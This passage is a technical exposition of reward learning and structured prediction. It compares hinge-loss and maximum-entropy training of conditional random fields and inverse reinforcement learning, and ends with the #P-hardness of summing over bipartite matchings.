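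The projection algorithm of Abbeel and Ng updates the reward weights by the regularised perceptron step with λ = 1. It tries to match the expert's feature counts with a mixture of policies. The reward weights are the expert's counts minus the mixture's, so the planner looks for a policy that supplies what the mixture lacks. The algorithm then adds this policy to the mixture in the proportion that brings the mixture's counts closest to the expert's. That proportion is the step size of the perceptron update.

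Suppose the algorithm starts from P2. The expert's counts are (4, 0) and P2's are (1, 2), so the first reward weights are (3, −2), with 3 for pavement and −2 for mud. The planner returns P1, which matches the expert exactly, and the algorithm stops. The next weights would be (4, 0) − (4, 0) = (0, 0). With no loss in the objective, zero weights give a hinge loss of zero and also minimise the regularisation term, so the optimum is again the all-zero reward.

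Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns policies, and they don't claim that it recovers the expert's reward. They prove that some mixture of these policies performs nearly as well as the expert under any bounded reward that is linear in the features. One version of the algorithm chooses the reward weights with a support vector machine, which separates the expert's feature counts from those of all the policies found so far. On a 128 × 128 grid, this version and the projection version converged at similar speeds, with projection slightly faster.

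A mixture is awkward for a parser, which should return the same tree every time it is given the same sentence. Neu and Szepesvári therefore dropped the mixing and kept the weights that gave the best parses on a separate set of sentences. In their experiments, parsers trained with the maximum margin method performed significantly better than those trained with the three reduced algorithms.

### When loss-augmented search is easy

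Loss-augmented search is no harder than ordinary search if the loss splits over the same parts as the score. The trainer adds each part's loss to its score and runs the usual algorithm unchanged on the totals. For word alignment, the trainer adds 1 to the score of every pair that is not in the correct alignment and runs the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matchings. For parsing, it adds 1 to the score of every constituent that is not in the correct tree and runs CKY.

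Subtracting 1 from the cost of every edge off the demonstrated route can make some costs negative, and a shortest-path algorithm may then fail or loop forever. Ratliff and colleagues restrict the weights to keep costs positive. On a map without cycles, dynamic programming works even with negative costs.

The loss can count missing parts as well as wrong ones. The number of correct pairs that an alignment misses is the total number of correct pairs minus the number it includes. The total is the same for every alignment, so it doesn't affect the search, and the trainer can simply subtract 1 from the score of each correct pair. Similarly, for parsing, Neu and Szepesvári lower the score of each grammar rule in proportion to how often the treebank tree uses it.

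F1, the usual measure of parsing accuracy, does not split. It is twice the number of constituents that the predicted and correct trees share, divided by the total number of constituents in both. Suppose the correct tree has ten constituents. If a parser has produced five constituents, all correct, its F1 is 10/15, and one more wrong constituent lowers it by 0.042. If it has produced ten, of which five are correct, its F1 is 10/20, and one more wrong constituent lowers it by only 0.024. The cost of a mistake depends on the rest of the tree, so the trainer can't give each constituent a loss of its own. (In the strict format from the parsing MDP, every tree for a sentence has the same number of constituents, and there F1 would split after all.)

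A parser can still use F1 in its search by storing, for each span and symbol, the best subtree for every combination of size and number of correct constituents, but this makes the table much bigger. Most people would probably train with a count of wrong constituents and report F1 afterwards.

### Learning a reward without repeated planning

Training runs the search for every example in every round, so the computation time adds up even when each search is easy. The problem is worse in large MDPs with random transitions, where finding an optimal policy for each new set of weights can take a long time. Klein, Geist and colleagues avoid this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (2012) with an algorithm called SCIRL.

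SCIRL treats each state as an input and the expert's action there as its correct label. The score of action a in state s is w · μ(s, a), where μ(s, a) is the vector of expected discounted feature counts from taking a once and following the expert's policy afterwards. If the reward is linear in the features with weights w, this score is the expected discounted reward of doing so. If the expert's action scores highest in every state, then no single change of action would improve on the expert, which in an MDP means that the expert's policy is optimal for that reward.

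The training objective is the hinge loss again, with a maximum over a handful of actions instead of all trajectories. The vectors μ(s, a) don't depend on w, so SCIRL can estimate them once, before training, by evaluating one known policy. This is much easier than repeatedly finding an optimal policy. Klein and colleagues prove that the expert is close to optimal for the learned reward if the classifier rarely errs and the estimates of μ are accurate.

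But μ(s, a) must also cover actions the expert never took. With a simulator, the learner can try such an action and then let the expert take over. When only recordings are available, Klein and colleagues use the heuristic that a wrong action merely delays the expert by one step, so its μ is the discount factor times the μ of the right action. All wrong actions in a state then have the same score, and the classifier can only learn to assign a high value to the expert's subsequent trajectory.

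This crude rule worked well on a simulated three-lane motorway. With about a hundred recorded steps, SCIRL did as well as the projection algorithm, which had an exact model of the traffic, and both came close to the expert. With 400 steps, SCIRL ran about a hundred times faster than 70 rounds of projection. An ordinary classifier trained on those 400 steps did worse than SCIRL trained on about ten. SCIRL is less useful for parsing, because CKY is already fast and a treebank doesn't record how an annotator would finish a tree after a mistake.

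### Training with an inexact search

Many models have no known fast exact search, so training has to use an approximate one. In *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable*, Finley and Joachims (2008) divide the approximations into two kinds. Undergenerating methods search only some of the outputs. Greedy search, for example, repeatedly makes the single change that raises the score most, and it can stop at an output that is not the best one. Overgenerating methods, or relaxations, search all the outputs plus some invalid ones. A typical relaxation lets a yes-or-no label take fractional values such as ½, which turns a hard integer problem into a linear programme.

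The cutting-plane algorithm stops after a polynomial number of steps with either kind of approximation, but the guarantees differ. An undergenerating search may overlook an output that violates its margin, so training can stop while violations remain. Finley and Joachims bound how far the result can be from the true minimum if the search always finds an output with at least a known fraction of the best possible score. A relaxation covers every real output, so when training stops, all the original inequalities hold to within the tolerance. The average slack still bounds the training loss if the model uses the same relaxation to make predictions. However, the relaxation also adds inequalities for unreal outputs, so the weights may not be optimal for the original problem.

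Finley and Joachims tested this on multi-label classification, in which a news article can be about both "Iraq" and "oil". Their model has a weight for every pair of labels, which makes exact search intractable in general. They kept to at most 14 labels so that they could also train with an exhaustive search for comparison. Besides greedy search, they tried loopy belief propagation, which passes messages between the labels as if their connections formed no loops. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels on test data when each model predicts with the search it was trained with:

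| Dataset | Greedy | Loopy belief propagation | Relaxation | Exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scene | 10.67 | 10.54 | 10.49 | 10.06 |
| Yeast | 21.62 | 24.32 | 20.49 | 20.23 |
| Reuters | 5.32 | 15.80 | 6.38 | 5.59 |
| Mediamill | 23.39 | 22.83 | 18.29 | 18.75 |
| Synthetic 1 | 8.86 | 13.94 | 8.94 | 6.86 |
| Synthetic 2 | 7.27 | 10.00 | 6.29 | 7.04 |

Training with loopy belief propagation did badly. On Reuters and the second synthetic dataset, its error equaled that of a program that gives every input the same labels, so it apparently learned nothing useful. Loopy belief propagation sometimes returns very poor outputs, and the cutting-plane algorithm then finds no more violations and stops too early. The relaxation came close to exact training on most of the datasets, though greedy search beat it on Reuters.

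On Yeast, the model trained with exact search got 20.23 per cent of labels wrong when it also used exact search for prediction, but 45.90 per cent when it used the relaxation, which left 84 per cent of the labels at ½. The model trained with the relaxation got between 20.45 and 20.49 per cent wrong whichever search it used for prediction, and the relaxation left only 0.43 per cent of its labels at ½. A label of ½ always incurs some loss in training, so training with the relaxation favours weights for which the relaxation gives definite labels.

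That only works if such weights exist. *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference* (Kulesza and Pereira, 2007) gives a small problem where they don't. Three nodes form a triangle. The first can take label A or B, the second B or C, and the third C or A. An edge adds its score when its two ends have the same label, which can happen for only one edge at a time. Suppose the edge scores are 4, 3 and 3. The best labelling that gives each node a single label scores 4, but the relaxation allows every node to take half of each of its labels, which adds half of every edge's score, for a total of 5.

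Suppose that the training data contain this triangle and its two rotations, with the 4 on a different edge each time, and that the correct labelling always matches the ends of that edge. Equal weights on the three edges get every example right with exact search, but no positive weights do with the relaxation. The edge with the 4 ranks first in every example only if 4 times the weight of any edge exceeds 3 times the weight of any other. The half-and-half labelling then scores at least 4.25 times the weight of the edge with the 4, while the correct labelling scores 4 times that weight. Yet this relaxation never overstates the best score by more than half, which is a fairly good guarantee for an approximation algorithm.

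In their other example, suitable weights exist, but the perceptron moves away from them. The model has four nodes, and the exact answer depends on the sign of α + β, where α and β are weighted sums of the features of two types of node. Loopy belief propagation slightly overcounts one type and uses the sign of α + 1.089β instead. On a training set of two examples, the weights (1, −1) give the right answers under loopy belief propagation. Starting from zero, the perceptron gets both examples wrong in every pass, and the two corrections add up to (−0.05, 0.05), the opposite direction. With exact inference, the perceptron would move in the right direction. A grid search over the weights would find a solution, so the failure comes from combining loopy belief propagation with the perceptron update.

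Relaxations don't have that problem, because a relaxed search is an exact search over a larger set of outputs. Kulesza and Pereira use this to carry over the standard guarantee for the perceptron. If some weights of length 1 put the correct output at least γ ahead of every other output, including the unreal ones, and every other output's feature counts are within R of the correct output's, the perceptron makes at most R²/γ² mistakes. The triangle fails the first condition. Martins, Smith and Xing (2009) extended the theory of maximum margin training with relaxations and proposed penalising weights that make the search slow, so that training accounts for the speed of prediction as well as its accuracy.

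## Maximum likelihood training

Maximum likelihood training compares the demonstration with every possible output at once, whereas the hinge loss compares it with one rival output at a time, found by loss-augmented search. Maximum likelihood training therefore requires a model that turns scores into probabilities, and structured prediction and IRL use the same model.

### One model with two names

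In structured prediction, the model is the conditional random field (CRF), which Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira, in *Conditional Random Fields*, introduced in 2001 for labelling sequences such as the words of a sentence. It gives each output a probability proportional to its exponentiated score:

P(y | x) = exp(w · f(x, y)) / Z(x)

The partition function Z(x) is the sum of exp(w · f(x, y)) over all y in Y(x), and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Raising an output's score by 1 multiplies its probability relative to each other output by e ≈ 2.7.

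Older sequence models, such as hidden Markov models, had to assign a probability to the sentence as well as to its labels, which required strong independence assumptions. A conditional random field takes the sentence as given, so its features can overlap and can refer to words before or after the one it is labelling. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (Sutton and McCallum, 2010) describes structured prediction as a combination of graphical modelling, which represents many related variables compactly, and classification, which can use large sets of input features.

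In IRL, the model comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With deterministic transitions, a trajectory ζ has the probability

P(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z

where Z sums over all trajectories from the start state to a terminal state. If x is the map with its start and destination, and y is the route, this is the CRF formula. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, point out that their model can be read as a chain CRF. They also note a difference in how people use the two. In recognition tasks, each label usually depends on nearby observations, whereas a driver's choice at a junction depends on the roads all the way to the destination.

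Both methods choose weights that minimise the negative log probability of the demonstrations. For one demonstration y*, this is

ℓ(w) = log Z(x) − w · f(x, y*)

The hinge loss subtracts the demonstration's score from the largest value of w · f(x, y) + L(y) instead of from log Z(x).

Z may be an infinite sum for routes, because a driver can go round the block any number of times, whereas a sentence of five words always has exactly five labels. Suppose that two different loops lead from a junction back to itself, each with cost c. There are 2ⁿ ways to drive n loops, and together they multiply a route's contribution to Z by (2e^(−c))ⁿ. The sum is finite only if c is greater than log 2 ≈ 0.69. If c is 0.5, a shortest-path search still works, but Z is infinite. According to Ziebart and colleagues, the best weights always give a finite Z if the demonstrations end after finitely many steps. In their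 experiments, they summed over a limited class of reasonably good routes, which was faster and reduced the problem with cycles.

### Observed minus expected feature counts

The gradient of log Z is

∇ log Z(x) = (1/Z(x)) × Σ exp(w · f(x, y)) f(x, y) = Σ P(y | x) f(x, y)

This is the vector of expected feature counts under the model, E[f]. The gradient of the loss is therefore E[f] − f(x, y*), and a training step adds a multiple of f(x, y*) − E[f] to the weights. The maximum margin update has the same form, with the feature counts of ỹ in place of E[f]. The loss is convex because its matrix of second derivatives is the covariance matrix of the feature counts, which is positive semidefinite.

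In the three-route example with cost weights (1, 1), the scores are −4, −3 and −4. Their exponentials are 0.0183, 0.0498 and 0.0183, so Z is 0.0864, and the probabilities of P1, P2 and P3 are 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212. The expected counts are

0.212 × (4, 0) + 0.576 × (1, 2) + 0.212 × (3, 1) = (2.06, 1.36)

For cost weights, the gradient of the loss is the observed counts minus the expected counts, (4, 0) − (2.06, 1.36) = (1.94, −1.36). The maximum margin subgradient at the same weights was (3, −2). The two differ in direction by less than two degrees, but the likelihood gradient is only about two-thirds as long. The likelihood gradient is a weighted sum of the corrections for the two wrong routes, 0.576 × (3, −2) + 0.212 × (1, −1), and P1 contributes nothing.

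With a step size of 0.1 and no regularisation, training proceeds as follows:

| Cost weights (paved, muddy) | Probabilities of P1, P2, P3 | Expected counts | Gradient | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 | (2.06, 1.36) | (1.94, −1.36) | 1.55 |
| (0.81, 1.14) | 0.348, 0.402, 0.250 | (2.54, 1.05) | (1.46, −1.05) | 1.06 |
| (0.66, 1.24) | 0.462, 0.280, 0.258 | (2.90, 0.82) | (1.10, −0.82) | 0.77 |

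After two steps, P1 is the most probable route. Maximum margin training had reached zero hinge loss by this point and stopped, but the maximum likelihood gradient never reaches zero. The expected counts can equal (4, 0) only if P1 has a probability of 1, which is impossible with finite weights. In practice, the trainer adds the same regularisation term as before, so the weights converge to finite values.

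Any gradient method can perform the minimisation. Lafferty and colleagues originally used iterative scaling, which changes each weight in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected counts. The simpler of their two versions divides every change by a constant that grows with the length of the longest training sequence, so it can be very slow. Ziebart and colleagues used multiplicative updates like those of MWAL.

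### The maximum entropy argument

Ziebart and colleagues derived probabilities that are exponential in the score by addressing a problem with Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. When the demonstrator is not optimal, the learner needs a mixture of policies to match the demonstrator's feature counts, and many different mixtures can match them. Suppose the map had a fourth route, P4, with four paved edges like P1. A distribution could move all of P1's probability to P4 without changing the expected counts, although the features give no reason to prefer P4.

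They solve this with Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy. Among all distributions whose expected feature counts equal the demonstrated average f̃, they choose the one with the largest entropy, −Σ P(y) log P(y). Entropy is largest when the probabilities are as even as the constraint allows, so P1 and P4 get equal probability.

The exponential form follows from Lagrange multipliers. Let w be the multipliers for matching the counts and ν the multiplier for making the probabilities add up to one. The function to maximise is

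−Σ P(y) log P(y) + w · (Σ P(y) f(y) − f̃) + ν(Σ P(y) − 1)

Setting its derivative with respect to P(y) to zero gives

−log P(y) − 1 + w · f(y) + ν = 0

so P(y) is proportional to exp(w · f(y)). The reward weights are the multipliers. The constraint E[f] = f̃ is also the condition for the average likelihood gradient to be zero, so maximising entropy under this constraint and maximising the likelihood of the exponential model lead to the same weights.

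This removes the all-zero reward from the solutions. With zero weights, the three routes are equally probable and the expected counts are (2.67, 1), which do not match (4, 0). The solution may still not be unique. If every route on a map had the same number of edges, adding the same constant to both cost weights would leave every probability unchanged.

Matching the counts also preserves Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. If the demonstrator's true reward weights are v, then v · E[f] = v · f̃, so the model's average reward equals the demonstrator's for any v. With a finite number of demonstrations, the model matches the demonstrator's true average only approximately. Ziebart and colleagues say their bound on this error depends only on the logarithm of the number of features, whereas margin methods rely on techniques that scale linearly. The guarantee applies to a planner that samples routes from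 the model, but not to one that always takes the most probable route, because that planner's feature counts generally differ from the demonstrator's.

### Summing over a million routes

Suppose a journey has twenty stages, and at each stage the driver chooses between a paved edge and a muddy edge to the same next junction. There are 2²⁰ routes, just over a million, but only 21 junctions. Because the routes share junctions, a program can compute Z without listing every route.

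The method uses the soft value function V(s), the logarithm of the summed exponentiated rewards of all continuations from state s. Every continuation consists of an action a, which leads to some state s′, and then a continuation from s′. The exponential of the total reward is the product of the exponentials of these two parts, so the sum over continuations from s′ can be computed once and reused:

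V(s) = log Σ exp(r(s, a) + V(s′))

The sum is over the actions available in s, and V is 0 at terminal states. The program works backwards from the destination and ends with V(start) = log Z.

With cost weights (1, 2), V is 0 at the destination and log(e^(−1) + e^(−2)) ≈ −0.687 one stage before it. Each earlier stage adds another −0.687, so log Z is −13.73. The program evaluates 40 actions to compute it.

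The gradient also needs the expected feature counts, and a forward pass supplies them. The probability of taking action a in state s is

π(a | s) = exp(r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s))

Multiplying these probabilities along a route cancels all the soft values except the first and last, leaving exp(total reward) / Z, so the policy π produces exactly the model's distribution over whole routes. The probabilities at each junction depend on V(s′), which depends on everything that could follow. In models that score only the next step and normalise there, they do not depend on what could follow.

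Let D(s) be the expected number of visits to s. The program sets D to 1 at the start and passes it forward:

D(s′) = Σ D(s) π(a | s)

The sum is over every state-action pair that leads to s′. Summing D(s) π(a | s) φ(s, a) over all states and actions gives E[f]. In the example, the probability of choosing pavement at each stage is 0.731, so a route has on average 14.6 paved edges and 5.4 muddy ones. The all-paved route is the most probable, but with a million alternatives its probability is only 0.2 per cent.

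This is the forward-backward algorithm of sequence labelling. For a sentence, a state is a position and the label of the word there. Lafferty and colleagues build a matrix for each position from the exponentiated scores of all transitions between neighbouring labels, and Z is one entry of the product of these matrices. Multiplying from the right gives their backward vector β, whose logarithm is the soft value function, and multiplying from the left gives a forward vector α, which sums over all the ways to reach a state. The probability of a label at a given position is αβ/Z, the same quantity as D.

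Parsing works in much the same way. Expanding a constituent leaves two parts to finish, so their soft values add up, and the recursion sums over rules and split points:

V(N, i, j) = log Σ exp(σ(R) + V(left part) + V(right part))

This is CKY with its maximum replaced by a sum of exponentials, and its running time grows at the same rate.

For a deterministic MDP without cycles, each pass evaluates every state-action pair once, so the running time is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. Labelling n words with K possible labels takes about nK² operations. Five words and ten labels give 100,000 possible labellings but only a little over 400 transitions. On a map with cycles, the program makes L passes, where L is the maximum number of steps in a route. Each pass over Ziebart and colleagues' map of Pittsburgh, which had over 300,000 road segments, evaluates 900,000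 transitions between segments.

Finding the best output by dynamic programming requires the same amount of computation, since it visits the same pairs and takes a maximum where this recursion takes a sum. But a search such as A* can skip most of a map once it has found a good enough route, whereas a sum has to include every route. For some outputs, including matchings, no such recursion over a small set of states is known.

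*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) found that the published algorithms of Ziebart and colleagues compute only approximate visit frequencies, and that most public implementations had copied them. The paper gives an exact algorithm, adapted from the one for chain CRFs, that also handles demonstrations of different lengths. It adds an artificial end state with zero reward and pads shorter trajectories with visits to that state until all have the same length. With padding, the amount of computation grows linearly rather than quadratically with the length of the longest demonstration. Padding made training about ten times faster on a 16-square grid and about a hundred times faster on a 64-square grid.

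On the smaller grid, where moves had random outcomes, the exact method gave the demonstrations a log-likelihood of −133, compared with −336 for the 2008 algorithm. Part of that difference may come from the 2008 algorithm's heuristic for random transitions.

Another practical problem is that a computer rounds e^(−1000) to zero, and then log Z has no value. Snoswell and colleagues use the standard remedy, which is to take out the largest term c before exponentiating:

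log Σ exp(xᵢ) = c + log Σ exp(xᵢ − c)

### Lowering the temperature

If c in the last formula is the best score, every term in the remaining sum is at most 1 and one equals 1, so log Z is between c and c + log N, where N is the number of outputs. In the twenty-stage example, the best score is −20 but log Z is −13.73, because the sum also includes a million slightly worse routes.

A temperature T > 0 controls how much they add. Replace log Z in the loss with

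T log Σ exp(w · f(x, y) / T)

This lies between the best score and the best score plus T log N, so as T approaches zero it tends to the best score. At T = 0.1 it is already −19.9999 for the twenty stages. Making the same change in the recursion turns it, in the limit, into

V(s) = max of r(s, a) + V(s′)

which is ordinary planning. The probabilities concentrate on the best output ŷ, and the expected counts tend to f(x, ŷ). The likelihood gradient therefore tends to f(x, ŷ) − f(x, y*), and its update to that of the structured perceptron. If several outputs tie for the best score, the limit is the average of their feature counts, which still gives a valid subgradient.

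For the three routes at cost weights (1, 1), the gradient changes quickly:

| Temperature | Probability of P2 | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.576 | (1.94, −1.36) |
| 0.5 | 0.787 | (2.47, −1.68) |
| 0.25 | 0.965 | (2.91, −1.95) |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | (3.00, −2.00) |

The maximum likelihood objective becomes the maximum margin objective, the structured hinge loss H(w), when the loss L(y) is added to each score before taking the soft maximum and the temperature goes to zero. The two objectives therefore differ only in the temperature and the loss term.

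Dividing every score by a temperature T gives the same probabilities as multiplying all the weights by 1/T. A CRF does not need a separate temperature because training adjusts it through the size of the weights. Neu and Szepesvári observe that the maximum entropy update is close to the perceptron update when the best trajectory is much more probable than the rest, which happens when the weights are large.

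### Demonstrators who are not optimal

The size of the weights also matters in this model, because larger weights describe a more consistent driver. Cost weights (1, 2) and (10, 20) rank all routes identically, but the first pair gives P1 a probability of 58 per cent and the second gives it 99.99 per cent.

Neu and Szepesvári questioned whether maximum entropy IRL is IRL at all, since its objective uses no optimal policy. Ziebart and colleagues' answer is that demonstrated behaviour may well be suboptimal, at least for the features the learner observes. A taxi driver might know about a traffic jam that is missing from the map, or choose differently on different days. Maximum margin planning has trouble when no reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

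Suppose a driver makes ten trips and takes P1 four times and P2 and P3 three times each. Maximum likelihood gives cost weights of about (0.29, 0.58), which reproduce these proportions exactly, and best-output search with these weights returns P1. The average hinge loss, with a loss of 1 for any wrong route and no regularisation, is smallest at (0, 0), where all routes tie. This failure to pick out the most common route is an example of the hinge loss's lack of Fisher consistency. If the driver had taken P1 six times and the other routes twice each, the hinge loss would have been smallest at (1, 2), which also predicts P1.

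The probabilities are also useful after training. If a driver has gone from A to B, a program can infer the destination by multiplying the prior probability of each possible destination G by Z(B to G) / Z(A to G), then normalising over the destinations. Each Z sums over the routes between two points. A maximum margin planner cannot assign a probability to the route it predicts.

However, the exponential model of noise makes a route more probable when the route is duplicated. Suppose the council splits the muddy track on P2 into two parallel tracks of the same length, so that the map has two copies of P2. At cost weights (1, 1), the total probability of going that way rises from 58 to 73 per cent, though a driver would hardly find it more attractive than before. Such duplicates do not affect best-output search.

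Another answer to Neu and Szepesvári is to find an objective for which the model's policy is optimal. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent that maximises its reward plus the entropy of its choices. When transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, this agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(r(s, a) + V(s′)), which is the policy π from the forward pass. In the three-route example at (1, 1), its average score is −3.42 and its entropy is 0.98, for a total of −2.45, which equals log Z. Always taking P2 would give a score of −3 and no entropy, for a lower total of −3.

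Zeng and colleagues prove that for linear rewards, fitting this agent by maximum likelihood is the dual of the maximum entropy problem, and that the two problems have the same optimal value. So the policy in maximum entropy IRL is optimal for an objective that includes a bonus for randomness. For taxi drivers, it seems more natural to treat this bonus as a description of the noise in their behavior than to suppose that they value randomness for its own sake.

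## When summing is harder than searching

The hinge loss contains a maximum over all outputs, and the likelihood loss contains a sum over them. For labelling a sentence or planning a route, dynamic programming computes either with about the same amount of computation. But finding the maximum can be easier than computing the sum, because there is sometimes a short proof that one output scores higher than all the others.

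In one-to-one word alignment, every word of one sentence pairs with exactly one word of the other, and pairing word i with word j has a score sᵢⱼ. Suppose each word has a number, uᵢ in the first sentence and vⱼ in the second, such that uᵢ + vⱼ is at least sᵢⱼ for every pair. A complete matching uses every word once, so its score can't exceed the sum of all these numbers, and a matching whose score equals that sum must be the best. For two twenty-word sentences, 40 such numbers are enough to prove that a matching is the best of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The Hungarian algorithm finds both the best matching and the numbers that prove it, in time that grows as n³ for sentences of n words.

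Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the sum. Tarlow, Adams and Zemel trace two styles of learning to this contrast in *Randomized Optimum Models for Structured Prediction*. One relies on optimisation and gives up probabilities, as maximum margin training does, and the other keeps the probabilities and approximates the sum.

### What #P-hard means

A sudoku solution is easy to check, even if it was hard to find. The class NP consists of questions about whether an easily checked solution exists, and the class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of questions about how many such solutions exist. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in #P.

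Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, because a nonzero count means that one exists. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. In 1979 Valiant proved that it is #P-hard to count perfect matchings, which pair off everyone on two lists using only permitted pairs, although finding one takes polynomial time. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, reports a proof that with enough parallel processors, the time to find one is only a power of log n.

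### Matching and the permanent

Let Mᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ). The exponentiated score of a matching is the product of its entries in M, one from each row and each column, so the partition function is

Z = Σ M₁π(1) × M₂π(2) × … × Mₙπ(n)

where the sum runs over all n! matchings π. This is the permanent of M. As Petterson, Caetano and colleagues, in *Exponential Family Graph Matching and Ranking*, point out, its definition is that of the determinant without the signs.

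Suppose that two three-word sentences have a score of 1 for each pair of words in the same position and 0 for every other pair. M then has e on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and there are six matchings:

| Matchings | Number | Exponentiated score of each | Probability of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity (all words in the same position) | 1 | e³ ≈ 20.09 | 0.664 |
| One word in the same position, two swapped | 3 | e ≈ 2.72 | 0.090 |
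| No word in the same position | 2 | 1 | 0.033 |

The permanent is e³ + 3e + 2 ≈ 30.24. The determinant subtracts the terms for the three swaps instead of adding them, so it is e³ − 3e + 2 ≈ 13.93.

Those minus signs make the determinant easy to compute. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves a determinant unchanged, so a program can clear out the entries below the diagonal and multiply the diagonal entries that remain, in about n³ steps. The same operation changes a permanent. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, and adding the first row to the second makes it ad + bc + 2ab.

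The hard cases in Valiant's result still come up in training, even though his matrices contain only zeros and ones and exponentiated scores are always positive. We can count the perfect matchings between two groups of 20 people by giving every permitted pair a score of 0 and every forbidden pair a score of −44. Each matching that uses only permitted pairs then adds exactly 1 to Z. All the other matchings together add less than a half, because there are at most 20! of them and each adds at most e⁻⁴⁴, which is smaller than 1/(2 × 20!). Rounding Z down therefore gives the count, so a fast exact method for computing Z would give a fast method for every problem in #P.

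The gradient requires the probability of each pair. In the three-word example, the first words pair with each other in the identity and in one of the swaps, so the probability of that pair is 0.664 + 0.090 = 0.754. In general, the probability that word i pairs with word j is Mᵢⱼ times the permanent of M with row i and column j deleted, divided by the permanent of M. If the demonstration is the identity and the only feature is the number of words in the same position, the observed count is 3 and the expected count is 2.26, so training would raise the feature's weight.

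Maximum margin training needs to run the Hungarian algorithm only once per example. Here, adding a loss of 1 to the score of each wrong pair makes all nine scores 1, so every matching has a total score of 3 and the hinge loss is zero.

Matchings therefore present an awkward choice between the hinge loss and maximum likelihood. *Efficient and Consistent Adversarial Bipartite Matching* (Fathony, Behpour and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with the same scores. Suppose that the correct matching is the identity 40 per cent of the time and each of the two matchings with no word in the same position 30 per cent of the time. The identity is then the prediction with the fewest expected errors, 1.8 wrong pairs. The scores above predict it, but their average hinge loss is 3.6, while scores of zero, which don't favour any matching, have a lower loss of 3. Maximum likelihood with an unrestricted model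 would reproduce the true probability of every pair and predict the identity, but it requires computing the permanent.

### Matching as an MDP

A matching can be built step by step as easily as a parse tree, by going through the first sentence in order and pairing each word with an unused word of the second. The state is the set of used words, the action is the choice of the next unused word, and the reward is the score of the new pair. Transitions are deterministic and the rewards add up to the score of the matching, so the equivalence with IRL holds exactly.

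The soft value recursion works too. For the three-word example, write B(S) for the sum of the exponentiated scores of all ways to finish from the set S, so that log B(S) is the soft value:

| Used words | B(S) |
| --- | --- |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 |
| {1, 2} | e |
| {1, 3} and {2, 3} | 1 |
| {1} | e × e + 1 × 1 = e² + 1 |
| {2} and {3} | e + 1 |
| None | e(e² + 1) + (e + 1) + (e + 1) = e³ + 3e + 2 |

The result is the permanent again. Which words are still available depends on the whole set used so far, so there are 2ⁿ states and n2ⁿ⁻¹ transitions between them. That is 12 transitions for three words, about 10 million for twenty and about 290 billion for thirty-four. For twenty words, this is far less work than listing all 20! matchings, but each extra word still roughly doubles the work.

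Ordinary planning in this MDP would need just as many steps. The best matching is easy to find only because the Hungarian algorithm works directly on the table of scores instead of the MDP. So the equivalence guarantees that the two fields have the same right answer, but it doesn't determine how quickly a program can compute it. Describing an output as a trajectory can hide the structure that makes the search fast.

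Exact summation is still practical for small problems. Petterson and colleagues put the limit at about 30 items, using a formula by Ryser that takes a similar number of steps. They know of no exact method for computing expected feature counts that improves on listing all the matchings. But when the features add up over pairs, as theirs do, a forward pass through the subset states computes the counts with about as much computation as the backward pass.

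A theorem from November 2026 implies that no choice of states can make the recursion for B(S) run in polynomial time. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes two proofs, from Anthropic and OpenAI, of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. They show that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. The recursion uses only additions and multiplications, so it needs more than polynomially many states. Anthropic's proof shows that the circuit's size must grow at least as fast as exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, which is more than any polynomial but far less than the 2ⁿ or so of the best known methods.

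Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* slightly overstates the theorem by summarising it as showing that nobody can compute the permanent in polynomial time. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary programs, which can also compare numbers and work on their digits. The evidence that these programs can't compute the permanent quickly is that a fast method would also solve every problem in #P.

Some estimates of how long counting must take relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each, takes exponential time in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it in October with an algorithm that also counts the solutions in subexponential time. This doesn't affect #P-hardness, because subexponential time can still be far more than polynomial. The algorithm also has no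 practical use yet. OpenAI announced a similar one, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

### Which outputs are easy

The table gives the position for the main kinds of output, with the reason for each entry. "Easy" means polynomial time.

| Output | Finding the best | Summing over all |
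| --- | --- | --- |
| Label sequences (chains) | Easy: one value per position and label | Easy: same recursion |
| Parse trees | Easy: one value per span and symbol | Easy: same recursion |
| Paths in a graph without cycles | Easy: one value per junction | Easy: same recursion |
| Spanning trees | Easy: add the best edges greedily, skipping any that close a loop | Easy: the sum is a determinant |
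| Bipartite matchings | Easy: Hungarian algorithm | #P-hard: the sum is a permanent |
| Graph cuts | Easy: reduces to a minimum-cut problem | #P-hard: with large weights, it counts the minimum cuts |
| Simple paths in a graph with cycles and non-negative costs | Easy: a loop never lowers the cost | #P-hard: it must leave out every path that revisits a junction |
| Tours of all cities | NP-hard: travelling salesman problem | #P-hard: it counts the tours that use only permitted roads |
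| General graphical models | NP-hard: they can encode any logical formula | #P-hard: it counts the formula's solutions |

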